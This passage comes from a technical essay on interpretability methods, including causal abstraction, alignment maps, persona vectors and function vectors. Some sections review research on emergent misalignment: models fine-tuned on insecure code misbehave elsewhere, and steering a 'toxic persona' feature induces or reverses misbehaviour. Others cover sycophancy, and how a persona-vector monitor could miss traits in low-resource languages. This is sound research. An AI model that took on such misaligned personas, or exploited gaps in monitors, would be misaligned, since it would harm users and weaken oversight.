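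They also count a 4.2% flip rate as a null result, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They point out that a swap can halve a preference without changing behaviour, for instance by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That's true, but GPT-2's average preference was much stronger, at odds of about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of it leaves odds of about 6 to 1, which is a real change. Counting flipped answers can also hide a contribution. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on single attention heads in layer 8, every head had an IIA of 0%, while the combined output of all the heads reached about 48%.

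Wu and colleagues' criticism of the fact-editing experiments is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues say that DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on others, like any trained model.

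People who want to control a model can use a direction that reliably changes its answer, whichever pathway the effect takes. But the pathway matters for the generalisation claim, because that claim is about what a feature's value predicts when the network runs normally.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS can only choose a rotation of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map, the function that translates activations into the variables of a high-level model, can be any one-to-one function of each layer. They proved that some map then fits any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

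1. Somebody could number the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. No two inputs give the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
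5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption excludes the hand-built same-or-different network, whose first hidden layer gives identical activations for the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy it if activations are not rounded. The third assumption can fail for language models in principle, since some words in a large vocabulary may never be a model's top prediction, though this seems rare.

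In the proof, the activations serve as an index to the inputs. Suppose the algorithm is circuit M, which checks separately whether each pair is the same and then compares the results, while the network solves the task in some other way. Each input has its own activation pattern, so the map can translate the pattern into a list of code numbers, each of which identifies the whole input. One of these numbers stands for B₁, whether the first pair is the same. That number need not reflect any comparison inside the network, because anyone who knows the input can work out B₁.

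Swapping that code number for the one from another input produces a list that mixes codes from two inputs. This never happens on an ordinary run, so the map can translate the mixture back into any activation pattern not already in use. It reads B₁ from the source's code and B₂ from the base's, computes the answer M would give, and outputs a pattern that the later layers turn into that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. There are infinitely many of them, so the map can remain one-to-one.

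In circuit M*, most of B₁'s apparent effect came from the operation on the variables. Here the map carries out the entire algorithm, and the network only has to output the map's answer.

Nobody could write out such a map for a real network, because it amounts to a lookup table over every input and every combination of swaps. Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. Still, the theorem shows that we learn nothing about a network from the fact that some alignment map fits, unless we restrict the maps. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on unseen inputs.

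### Testing the method on untrained networks

To find out how much of this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can learn non-linear one-to-one maps. They began with small networks trained on the same-or-different task. IIA was much lower in the third layer with rotations, as in the 2023 study, but close to perfect in every layer with the non-linear map, so the apparent location of the feature depended on the kind of map.

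The next test used networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most powerful map still reached an IIA of more than 80% in the first layer, where guessing would score about 50%. The exception was a high-level model that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the reversible network was too small to learn the right map.

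In the language model experiments, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models that researchers can examine at different stages of training, and the same kind of task with two names. The high-level model had one variable for the order of the names. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million didn't. Yet with a non-linear map, untrained models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%. An untrained model can't pick the right name on an ordinary run, so the map must have supplied the ability to pick it after every swap.

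Linear maps did much worse on untrained models. For the largest model, their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout, and simpler non-linear maps became perfect as training went on. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model represents the order of the names linearly, but that they can't formally justify the inference. The linear maps' IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the maps may have learned a little of the task themselves.

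The maps had worked on sentences held out from training, but IIA was low when the test sentences used a separate set of names. A map that has really found the order of the names should work with any names, so new names are a much better test than new sentences with familiar names.

Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some popular techniques for highlighting the pixels behind an image model's decision were unreliable because they gave similar results whether or not the model had been trained.

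Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need the same comparison, because they are usually trained without reference to the model's output. The activations of a transformer with random weights still reflect regularities in the input text. An SAE trained on them could find a direction that responds mainly to recipes, and people could label it easily, even though the later layers were never trained to use it. A fair control would train a second SAE on the same architecture with random weights, then compare how often each SAE's features change the output as their labels predict, as well as how easy the features are to label.

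### Many explanations for one network

Several explanations can also fit the same network without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks and tried to list every explanation that met the usual standards. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this with simpler logic gates in several ways, such as checking for "either but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

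The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Starting from circuits, the researchers found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each part had an average of about 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two and found that both fit, with 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

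As the researchers widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for realistic tasks. Apart from a little noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The number of explanations fell when the networks had to compute several gates at once, but it stopped falling significantly after four gates. Still, a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Nobody can run this kind of exhaustive search on a language model, so how far the problem extends is unknown.

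Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. The generalisation claim doesn't need a unique explanation either, since two different features can both predict the output. But perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't show that the network computes "either but not both" rather than the alternative. Choosing between them requires a test for which the two explanations predict different results, and the final output may not provide one.

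### A benchmark with known explanations

False positives are hard to count in most trained networks because nobody knows the correct explanation. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore assembled ten systems with known explanations in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. These include a gas, a population of predators and prey, a network of genes, an early microprocessor, and a transformer compiled from a program. For each system, they wrote a correct high-level model and an alignment map, then made incorrect versions by changing the model, the map or the conditions.

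Researchers tested more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. Only causal measures reliably separated correct explanations from incorrect ones. Some of the other measures compare outputs on ordinary runs, some compare how sensitive the outputs are to each input, and some test whether the explanation's variables can be decoded from the system's internal states. These were unreliable because a wrong mechanism can produce the right outputs and a system can contain information it never uses.

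Even among causal measures, the details mattered. In six further experiments, each with a fault designed to be hard to see, IIA detected only two of the faults. IIA checks only the output, so it can miss errors in intermediate variables. The measure that detected all six was the researchers' own, which they call the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). One version of it works like this:

1. Choose some variables of the high-level model at random and set them to random values.
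2. Choose low-level states at random from those that the alignment map translates into these values.
3. In some trials, also overwrite the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out.
4. Run both models, translate the low-level result and measure how far it is from the high-level one.
5. Average the differences over many trials. A correct explanation should score close to zero.

The second step tests screening off directly. In the made-up layer, setting f to 6 with different patterns across trials would expose the mismatched unit.

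The third step tests whether the variables outside the explanation are as irrelevant as the explanation implies. Without this step, CAE missed two of the six faults. In one of them, which Méloux and colleagues call the XOR leak, the full versions improved as the researchers sampled more interventions, but the versions without the step kept failing.

The overwriting has to use values that the neurons take on actual inputs, though. In the network that copies x, the correct explanation is that h₃ carries x, which leaves out h₁ and h₂. Overwriting h₂ with 3 adds 6 to the output, so the correct explanation fails because of a pathway that no input ever activates. If we instead overwrite h₁ and h₂ with their values from another input, h₂ stays at 0 and the explanation passes. The misleading direction still fails this version of the test. After its swap, the activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output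 is 5, but replacing h₃ with 7, its value when x = 7, raises the output to 11. The benchmark had a similar problem in one of the six experiments, where overwriting the left-out variables sometimes made the correct explanation score worse, so the fault was harder to detect.

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one, but rare errors require more. In the compiled transformers, one wrong explanation failed only when the first item in a sequence was the smallest. Longer sequences made this error rarer, so the number of interventions needed to detect it grew in proportion to sequence length. If an error appears in one trial in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 random trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This matters for safety claims because the rare inputs may be the important ones.

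The benchmark supports causal tests over the alternatives, but it's an easier setting than a trained language model. The researchers built every alignment map by hand, and the only transformers were compiled rather than trained. CAE also takes the alignment map as given and, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't by itself exclude maps complicated enough to fit anything. A low error therefore doesn't answer Sutter and colleagues' objection.

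### Controls for claims about features

A high IIA on its own is no longer good evidence that a feature has a causal role in a network. Researchers who claim one should also do the following:

- Choose the class of alignment maps before the search, preferably linear ones, and run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights.
- Compare the IIA with the network's accuracy on ordinary runs. If the network performs better after swaps than without them, the map has probably learned part of the task.
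- Test on inputs that differ in content from those used to find the feature, such as sentences with new names.
- Swap the whole layer as well as the direction. If the direction works and the whole layer doesn't, the swap has probably activated an unusual pathway.
- Replace activations outside the feature with values from other real inputs, and check whether the predictions that treat them as irrelevant still hold.

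By these standards, the 2023 same-or-different result is incomplete. It used a linear map, but the researchers measured IIA on the same data they used to find the rotation. The swaps in Claude are less vulnerable to this problem, because the Jacobian lens computes directions from average effects rather than adjusting them to make a particular swap work. These directions should also have almost no disconnected part, since the lens builds them entirely from effects on the final layer. Makelov's inactive pathway needs a disconnected part to supply the difference between base and source, so it probably doesn't explain the change from eight legs to six.

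## Experiments that use features to predict new cases

A high-level model that fits known cases may only describe them. Researchers usually choose the direction, the alignment map and sometimes the high-level model after seeing how the network behaves, so part of the fit comes from their choices. Predicting new cases is a harder test, because a researcher who writes the prediction down first can turn out to be wrong. If the generalisation claim is true of a feature, its value should predict what happens on inputs, tasks or training runs that nobody used to find the feature.

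Such a test needs a competitor, and the obvious one is a predictor that receives the raw activations. Since f is a function of h, the activations contain all the information that f does. With unlimited data, a predictor that uses all of h can't do worse than one that uses only f, but with little data it can. Suppose somebody has seen the matched unit respond to the harsh review, where h = (3, 0, 0) and the output is 2, and to the recipe, where h = (3, 0, 3) and the output is 0. The rule "output = f/3" fits both cases. So does "output = 2 − 2h₃/3", which uses the only neuron that differs between the two texts. For the negated compliment, h = (2, 4, 1), the rule based on f correctly predicts 2, while the rule based on neuron 3 predicts 1.33. (Neither rule is the unit's actual formula. The first succeeds because the new text has a feature value to which the unit has already responded.)

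If a predictor that uses the raw activations does better on new inputs than one that uses the feature, the feature leaves out something the output depends on. If it does worse, it has relied on details that happened to fit the old inputs. A tie suggests that reducing many activations to one number lost nothing relevant, as screening off requires, but it also means the prediction could be made equally well without the feature.

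### From implementation to prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard count even a contrived translation as implementation, so they need another way to separate good explanations from bad ones. They conclude that an algorithm explains a network's competence well when it helps predict behaviour in new circumstances. They concede that a causal abstraction would be enough for someone who wanted to explain one network at one time and had a complete list of its inputs and outputs. But researchers are almost never in that position, because they see only a small sample of what a network does and often want to know how it will behave after further training. Nor can anyone list every instance of a task like summarising a text.

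Predicting new cases this way requires the network to fit new inputs into the algorithm it already uses. To reuse circuit M for arrows, it must represent "both arrows point the same way" with the activation pattern it already uses for "both faces have the same expression". If it doesn't, B₂ represented at best the sameness of certain objects. A contrived alignment map gives little reason to expect success, because nothing in the network's own processing produces the right pattern from the new input. This is a better argument for simple maps than an appeal to naturalness, since it explains what simple maps are useful for. It also allows non-linear maps where the network organises its activations non-linearly.

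A feature can predict a network's answers without causing them. A falling barometer predicts storms even in places where nobody has tested it, though it doesn't cause them. Similarly, a feature that later layers don't use could predict the network's answers on new inputs as long as it stayed correlated with their actual cause. Prediction therefore has to be combined with interventions to support the claim that a feature plays a causal role.

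### Predicting when a model will be wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used interventions to find causal variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary inputs. They then used those variables to predict whether the model would answer unusual inputs correctly.

Their five tasks were the sentences with two names, a question about whether a price lies between two bounds, recall of facts, multiple-choice exam questions and an instruction-following task. The researchers took the high-level models from earlier research and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate their variables. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as by writing prices in lira instead of dollars, adding typos or using names from another language. The language model's accuracy fell each time, in one case from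 98% to 71%.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new input and record the value of the causal variable V.
2. Insert this value into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
3. Check whether each run gives the output that the high-level model predicts for that value.
4. Use the share of matches as the score. A high score predicts that the model's answer to the new input is right.

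If V really determines the answer, it shouldn't matter which familiar input supplies the rest of the activations. Huang and colleagues write this as an average over those remaining activations, B:

P(y | V) = average over B of P(y | V, B)

Value probing, which needs less compute, trains a linear classifier on familiar inputs to identify the value of the variable V, such as "first" or "second" for the position of a name. If the classifier has low confidence in the value on a new input, the method predicts that the model will answer incorrectly. Confidence may be low because the activations lie between those for two known values or far from all of them.

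The competitors were the model's confidence in its own output and linear classifiers (probes) trained on examples of right and wrong answers. One probe received the raw activations at the last token of the prompt, and another received the activations that carry the causal variable. The score was the AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Results for seven of the ten changes, with the best version of each method, were:

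| Change to the input | Model's confidence | Probe on raw activations | Probe on causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Names: another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Facts: another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Facts: different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Exam: distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
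| Instructions: longer | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Instructions: rephrased | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Value probing was much less reliable, scoring 0.87 when the researchers added typos to the price questions but only 0.61 for names from another language.

On familiar inputs, the probe on raw activations tied with the probe on the causal variable in four of the five tasks. On the price questions both scored 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. The exception was the sentences with two names, where the raw probe scored 0.82, the probe on the causal variable 0.91 and counterfactual simulation almost 1. When the inputs changed, the lead of the probe on the causal variable grew on the names, and it also did better on the price questions and the facts. Over all ten changes, the raw probe averaged 0.71 and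 the same kind of probe on the causal variable 0.78. Comparing these two probes is fairest, because counterfactual simulation also runs the rest of the network several times for each prediction, and some of its lead may come from that extra computation. The difference of 0.07 is moderate, and there was none on the exam questions, for which the high-level model captured only the multiple-choice format.

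The raw probe was also a fairly weak baseline, since it received activations from only one position in the prompt. Given enough examples, a probe with access to every position might learn the causal variable by itself. The two would then predict equally well, which wouldn't count against the variable. Counterfactual simulation has a practical advantage over any such probe because it needs no examples of wrong answers.

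The near-perfect score with names from another language is the most impressive result. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps had failed on new names, but Huang and colleagues' linear variable still played the same role with them. However, Huang and colleagues predicted only whether the model would be right, not what its output would be.

They also compared how well each variable predicted correct answers with its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Variables with higher IIA generally predicted better, but this pattern did not hold once IIA was close to 1. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted poorly on unusual inputs, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A high IIA therefore doesn't imply that a variable will be informative about new cases.

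### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues classify such inferences using the causal ladder of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference. Each rung covers a different kind of question, and evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next. Their running example is a language model refusing harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
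|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations correlate with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | What change would have made the model refuse this prompt, which it answered? | This change would have worked on this run | The change would work on other prompts |

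A label on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is on the lowest rung, even if it predicts very well when the feature will be active. Ablating a circuit is on the middle rung, as are swap and steering experiments. Evidence on the right rung can still be consistent with several answers. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can show which of them a direction represents. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable when the evidence rules out all but one value for it.

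An experimenter can run the same prompt through a language model twice, change an activation in one of the runs and compare the outputs. For a single run, then, the view that counterfactual claims about language models are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision seems too pessimistic. Describing the change is harder. For example, the experimenter may have made the model recognise a request as harmful, or may only have made a refusal more likely.

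On every rung of the causal ladder, a claim about new inputs also needs a reason to think that the relationship carries over to them. Huang and colleagues used interventions to locate their variables, then showed that the variables' association with correct answers held when the inputs changed. Research on a model's character has mostly tried to apply results across a larger change, from before a model's training to after it.

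### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, changes a model's weights. The function F in y = F(h) therefore changes too, and a direction found beforehand may no longer have the same effects. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed that some directions remain useful after fine-tuning. They introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and used them to forecast how fine-tuning would change a model's personality.

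The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to build one. Starting from a description of a trait in ordinary language, the researcher collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, and subtracts the averages:

v = average h with the trait − average h without it

The researcher does this at several layers and keeps the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. To forecast the effect of training, the researcher measures how far each training sample's activations differ from the base model's along v. If the difference is large and in the sycophantic direction, training on the samples should make the model more sycophantic. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports a strong correlation between such projections and the later change in behaviour. The projections also flagged harmful samples that content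 filters based on language models had missed, so they can detect something that a reader of the text misses.

The correlation is the weakest kind of causal evidence, because datasets that differ in their projection also differ in content, and either difference could explain the change in the model. A forecast should also outperform a baseline from training without any relevant data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's probability of naming various animals changed irregularly even after fine-tuning on data generated without a preference for any of them. Probabilities that started higher changed more, with a correlation of 0.83 across 40 cases in one setting and 0.87 across 60 in another. A researcher could therefore use the starting probabilities alone to predict which traits will be unstable.

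Raw activations are a poor baseline here. Each fine-tuning run provides only one data point, so with a few dozen runs and thousands of neurons, many weighted sums of activations would fit the results perfectly, and most would fail to predict the next run. A persona vector avoids this problem because the researcher fixes it beforehand. Random directions, or the overall size of the change in activations, would be fairer baselines.

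Behavioural data can also predict how training will change a model, without using features. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised each of 24 traits in three language models and measured the side effects on the other traits. They compared several ways of predicting these effects, none of which used activations. For fine-tuning on 50 examples of a trait, the best predictor was the same fine-tuning on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing the model to show the trait, without training it, gave 0.58. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35, and correlations between traits in humans gave 0.32.

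Persona vectors also come from getting a model to show a trait, so the 0.58 is a natural baseline for them. If projections on a persona vector don't predict side effects better than that, a researcher may as well change the prompt and observe the model's behaviour. Hunter and colleagues found no dominant predictor and concluded that this kind of generalisation remains hard to predict.

Some of their results show that forecasts based on a trait's name can be wrong. Fine-tuning for cooperation made the models comply more with harmful requests and made them less agreeable, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. The side effects also depended on the training method. Those of fine-tuning on examples correlated at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning that rewarded the same trait. A feature-level generalisation about training may therefore have to specify the training method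 as well as the trait.

The directions seem to last surprisingly well through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors for four traits from early versions of an OLMo 3 model and successfully used them to steer the finished assistant, which had gone through much more training. The paper concludes that later training inherits the persona and "only tunes its volume". Steering supports the narrower conclusion that the later layers still respond to these directions. It doesn't establish that the finished model's ordinary character depends on them.

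Features carry over less well between languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the English vector for the assistant's character had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the corresponding vectors for high-resource languages, but only 0.71 for low-resource ones. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) A similarity of 0.71 means the directions are about 45 degrees apart, so a monitor built on the English vector would miss about half of the low-resource vector's squared length. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, leaves open whether its overall pattern of which traits are easy to steer transfers between models or persists after fine-tuning.

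### Directions behind emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code, which they called emergent misalignment. A popular explanation is based on a feature. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper that reviews this research, training reduces the model's error faster by strengthening a persona it already has than by teaching it a narrow habit. A model that becomes more villainous will write insecure code, but it will also behave badly in other ways.

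*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is a clear case of the generalisation claim, because it predicts many effects from the value of one feature. That feature, which the paper calls the "toxic persona", was the SAE feature that most effectively steered the original model towards misalignment. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data and, among jailbreak prompts, on those written to give the model a different persona.

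Other models show the same basic result. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after such fine-tuning. Training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases, and steering also returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misbehavior.

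The return to normal is the more informative result, since many kinds of damage could make a model misbehave. But it doesn't establish that the feature caused the misbehaviour, because pushing a model hard enough away from villainy might suppress bad behaviour whatever its source. A better test would hold the feature at its original value throughout fine-tuning and check whether the model still learned to write insecure code without misbehaving elsewhere.

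*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines an earlier finding that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets end up with nearly the same misalignment direction. These models all started from one released checkpoint, so the finding supports generalising across datasets but not to models fine-tuned from other checkpoints, which might have different misalignment directions.

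The paper also notes that, in that work, the direction separating misaligned from aligned activations had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the direction that fine-tuning had added to the network. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, this is about 2.9 standard deviations above the average for random directions, so the two directions are nearly at right angles but not completely unrelated. Perhaps the added direction triggers later computations that produce the misaligned pattern. In that case, the misalignment direction would be a good sign of what training had done and could still affect the output, even though it wasn't the change that training made.

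How researchers extract a direction also affects what an experiment can show. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) extracts one by averaging the difference between misaligned and aligned responses to 50 prompts, and warns that the direction may also encode differences in content or style. Researchers learn little by extracting a direction from a misaligned model and then finding it in the same model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) has a better design. It extracts seven trait directions before fine-tuning and measures every later checkpoint against them, so changes during fine-tuning can't affect the directions.

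### Finding the inputs on which a model holds

A feature-level generalisation can fail on some inputs and be reliable on others. An average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70% might mean that a high-level model is slightly wrong on all inputs, or that it is exactly right for most inputs and useless for the rest. The difference matters for prediction because in the second case, a researcher who could recognise the inputs the model gets right could rely on it for those inputs.

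In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10. They could locate each number separately in the first four layers, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, no single model of the computation fitted all the inputs, though one in which the network first adds X and Y did better than one in which it first adds Y and Z.

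Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined several high-level models and assigned each input to one of them. For example, a combined model could describe the network as adding X and Y first when X is small, and Y and Z first when X is larger. Inputs that fit none of these models go to a trivial one, which specifies only that the network computes the total, not how. Because the trivial model is always correct but explains nothing, they also measured a hypothesis's strength, the share of inputs assigned to the other models.

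In a second task, with 64 logical formulas, single models covered all inputs when the researchers required only 80% IIA, but half or fewer when they required perfect IIA. At perfect IIA, one combination of models covered 75% of inputs and another covered 88%. Requiring more accuracy thus reduces the number of inputs a single model can cover, and combining models recovers some of them.

These figures describe the network more than they predict its behavior. The search measures which swaps succeed, then assigns each input to a model for which its swaps succeeded, so a good score on the selected inputs partly results from the selection. Even a poor hypothesis would happen to work on some inputs. To make a prediction, researchers need a rule that assigns a new input to a model before they test that input.

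Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add such a rule. They connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted result, and look for large groups where at least 98% of pairs are connected. Then they train a classifier to predict whether an unseen input belongs to a given group.

Li and colleagues first tried this on a version of GPT-2 Small trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons. A subspace in layer 7 seemed to carry the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 78%. The inputs on which the interventions worked were those where "A and B" was false. For these inputs the answer is C, so the subspace probably carried C. By repeating the procedure, they worked back to all the steps. They conclude that the network doesn't use the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)". To rule that formula out,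 one would also want to search for its intermediate steps and not find them.

High IIA within a group doesn't always show that a subspace has a causal effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues examined a subspace that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city. Its IIA on new examples was only 14.3%, but it reached about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. When both cities in a swap share a language, however, the correct answer doesn't change, so a subspace with no effect would also pass this test. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general. The groups in the logic task are better evidence, because C varied within them.

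The most useful result comes from Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model. Each prompt listed ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and ended with a question, such as who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by using the relevant statement's position in the list. Only 24% of all input pairs passed the swap test in both directions. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one, but not for those in the middle.

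A classifier that used only the statement's position selected new inputs on which interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 90%. IIA was 98% on the inputs selected by a classifier that used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from the model's activations, so the activations contained information that the position lacked. Near the ends of the list, the position predicts the model's behavior well, but the rest of the activations still add a little information.

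## Experiments that trace a feature's effects to its parts

A feature that predicts new cases well may still get all of its effects from its parts. To test for this inheritance, researchers measure the feature's effect on the output and compare it with the contribution of each component that writes or carries the feature. The residue is the part of the effect that these contributions don't account for. If the added-effects claim were true, some residue would remain however carefully researchers accounted for the parts. The equation y = F(h) rules this out for an ordinary run, but real experiments nearly always leave a residue, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the feature does something extra.

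### Why contributions may not add up

Take the hand-built same-or-different network and an input for which both pairs differ. An experimenter silences hidden units by setting them to 0:

| Units silenced | u₁ + u₂ | u₃ + u₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First pair's | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Second pair's | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Both pairs' | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Silencing either pair's units raises the output by 0.01, but silencing both pairs' units has no effect, so the combined effect is smaller than the 0.02 sum of the separate effects. This happens because the network compares the pairs. Making one pair look the same changes the answer, and making the other look the same changes it back. The weights determine the output in all four cases, whether neither pair is silenced, either one is, or both are.

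The size of a residue also depends on how the experimenter measures the contributions. For the negated compliment, h = (2, 4, 1), the matched unit outputs 2, but activating any one of the three neurons alone gives 0, which leaves a residue of 2. For the same unit and input, silencing each neuron alone while the other two stay active changes the output by −2, −2 and +2. These changes add up to −2, which is the effect of silencing all three, so there is no residue.

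Some researchers avoid the problem by using Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over every possible order of changing the parts. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, so they can't be used to test whether the parts act independently. In the same-or-different network, silencing the first pair's units adds 0.01 if done first and subtracts 0.01 if done second. Those units therefore have a Shapley value of 0, although silencing them alone changes the network's answer.

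A residue can also appear because the experimenter left out components or estimated an effect instead of measuring it. Both are measurement errors, and adding the missing components or running the actual intervention should remove them. Interactions between parts are real, but they leave no residue when the experimenter changes the parts together.

Only a residue that survived all of this would tell against inheritance. Steering the recipe with w, for example, changes its activations to (5, 1, 1), and the mismatched unit outputs 9. In a second run, an experimenter could ignore the feature and overwrite the three neurons with 5, 1 and 1. If the unit then gave a different output, the feature would have an effect that its carriers lack. But it computes 2 × 5 − 1 = 9 again. (On real hardware, tiny differences can appear because the order of additions affects rounding, so the experimenter should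 also repeat the same edit to see how large they are.)

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a feature directly out of its parts. If a prompt contains several pairs of opposites followed by a new word, a language model will often supply that word's opposite. The researchers looked for the attention heads that pass on which task the examples demonstrate:

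1. Run the model on many prompts for a task and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its recorded average and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this rise over prompts and tasks, and choose the heads with the highest averages.
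5. Add up the chosen heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they used 10 of the 448 heads. They added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, on prompts with no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. With 100 heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, average accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

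These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so ten heads recover a little over half of the examples' effect for GPT-J. The shortfall could be due to leaving out other heads, losing details in averaging, or adding the vector at only one layer. Step 3 could also miss heads that matter only in combination, just as activating neurons one at a time in the matched unit's layer missed their combined effect. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) still scores heads one at a time, over 37 tasks.

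The vector is by definition a sum, so it contains nothing beyond its parts, but its effect on the output is less simple. Adding it in late layers did much less than adding it earlier, so Todd and colleagues concluded that it triggers non-linear computations in the later layers. It also does more than favour likely answers, since a vector rebuilt to favour the same top 100 words as the antonym vector reached only 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original.

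Adding function vectors together does not always combine the abilities they produce. To get a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list, the researchers took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for naming the first country's capital and subtracted the one for copying the first item. GPT-J answered 60% of questions correctly with this vector, compared with 15% with a function vector taken from the task itself and 32% with ten examples in the prompt. But for translating the last word into French, the same kind of sum scored 6%, compared with 16% for the task's own vector and 45% for ten examples. The vectors add exactly in both cases, but that does not guarantee that the later layers will use the sum to perform the combined task.

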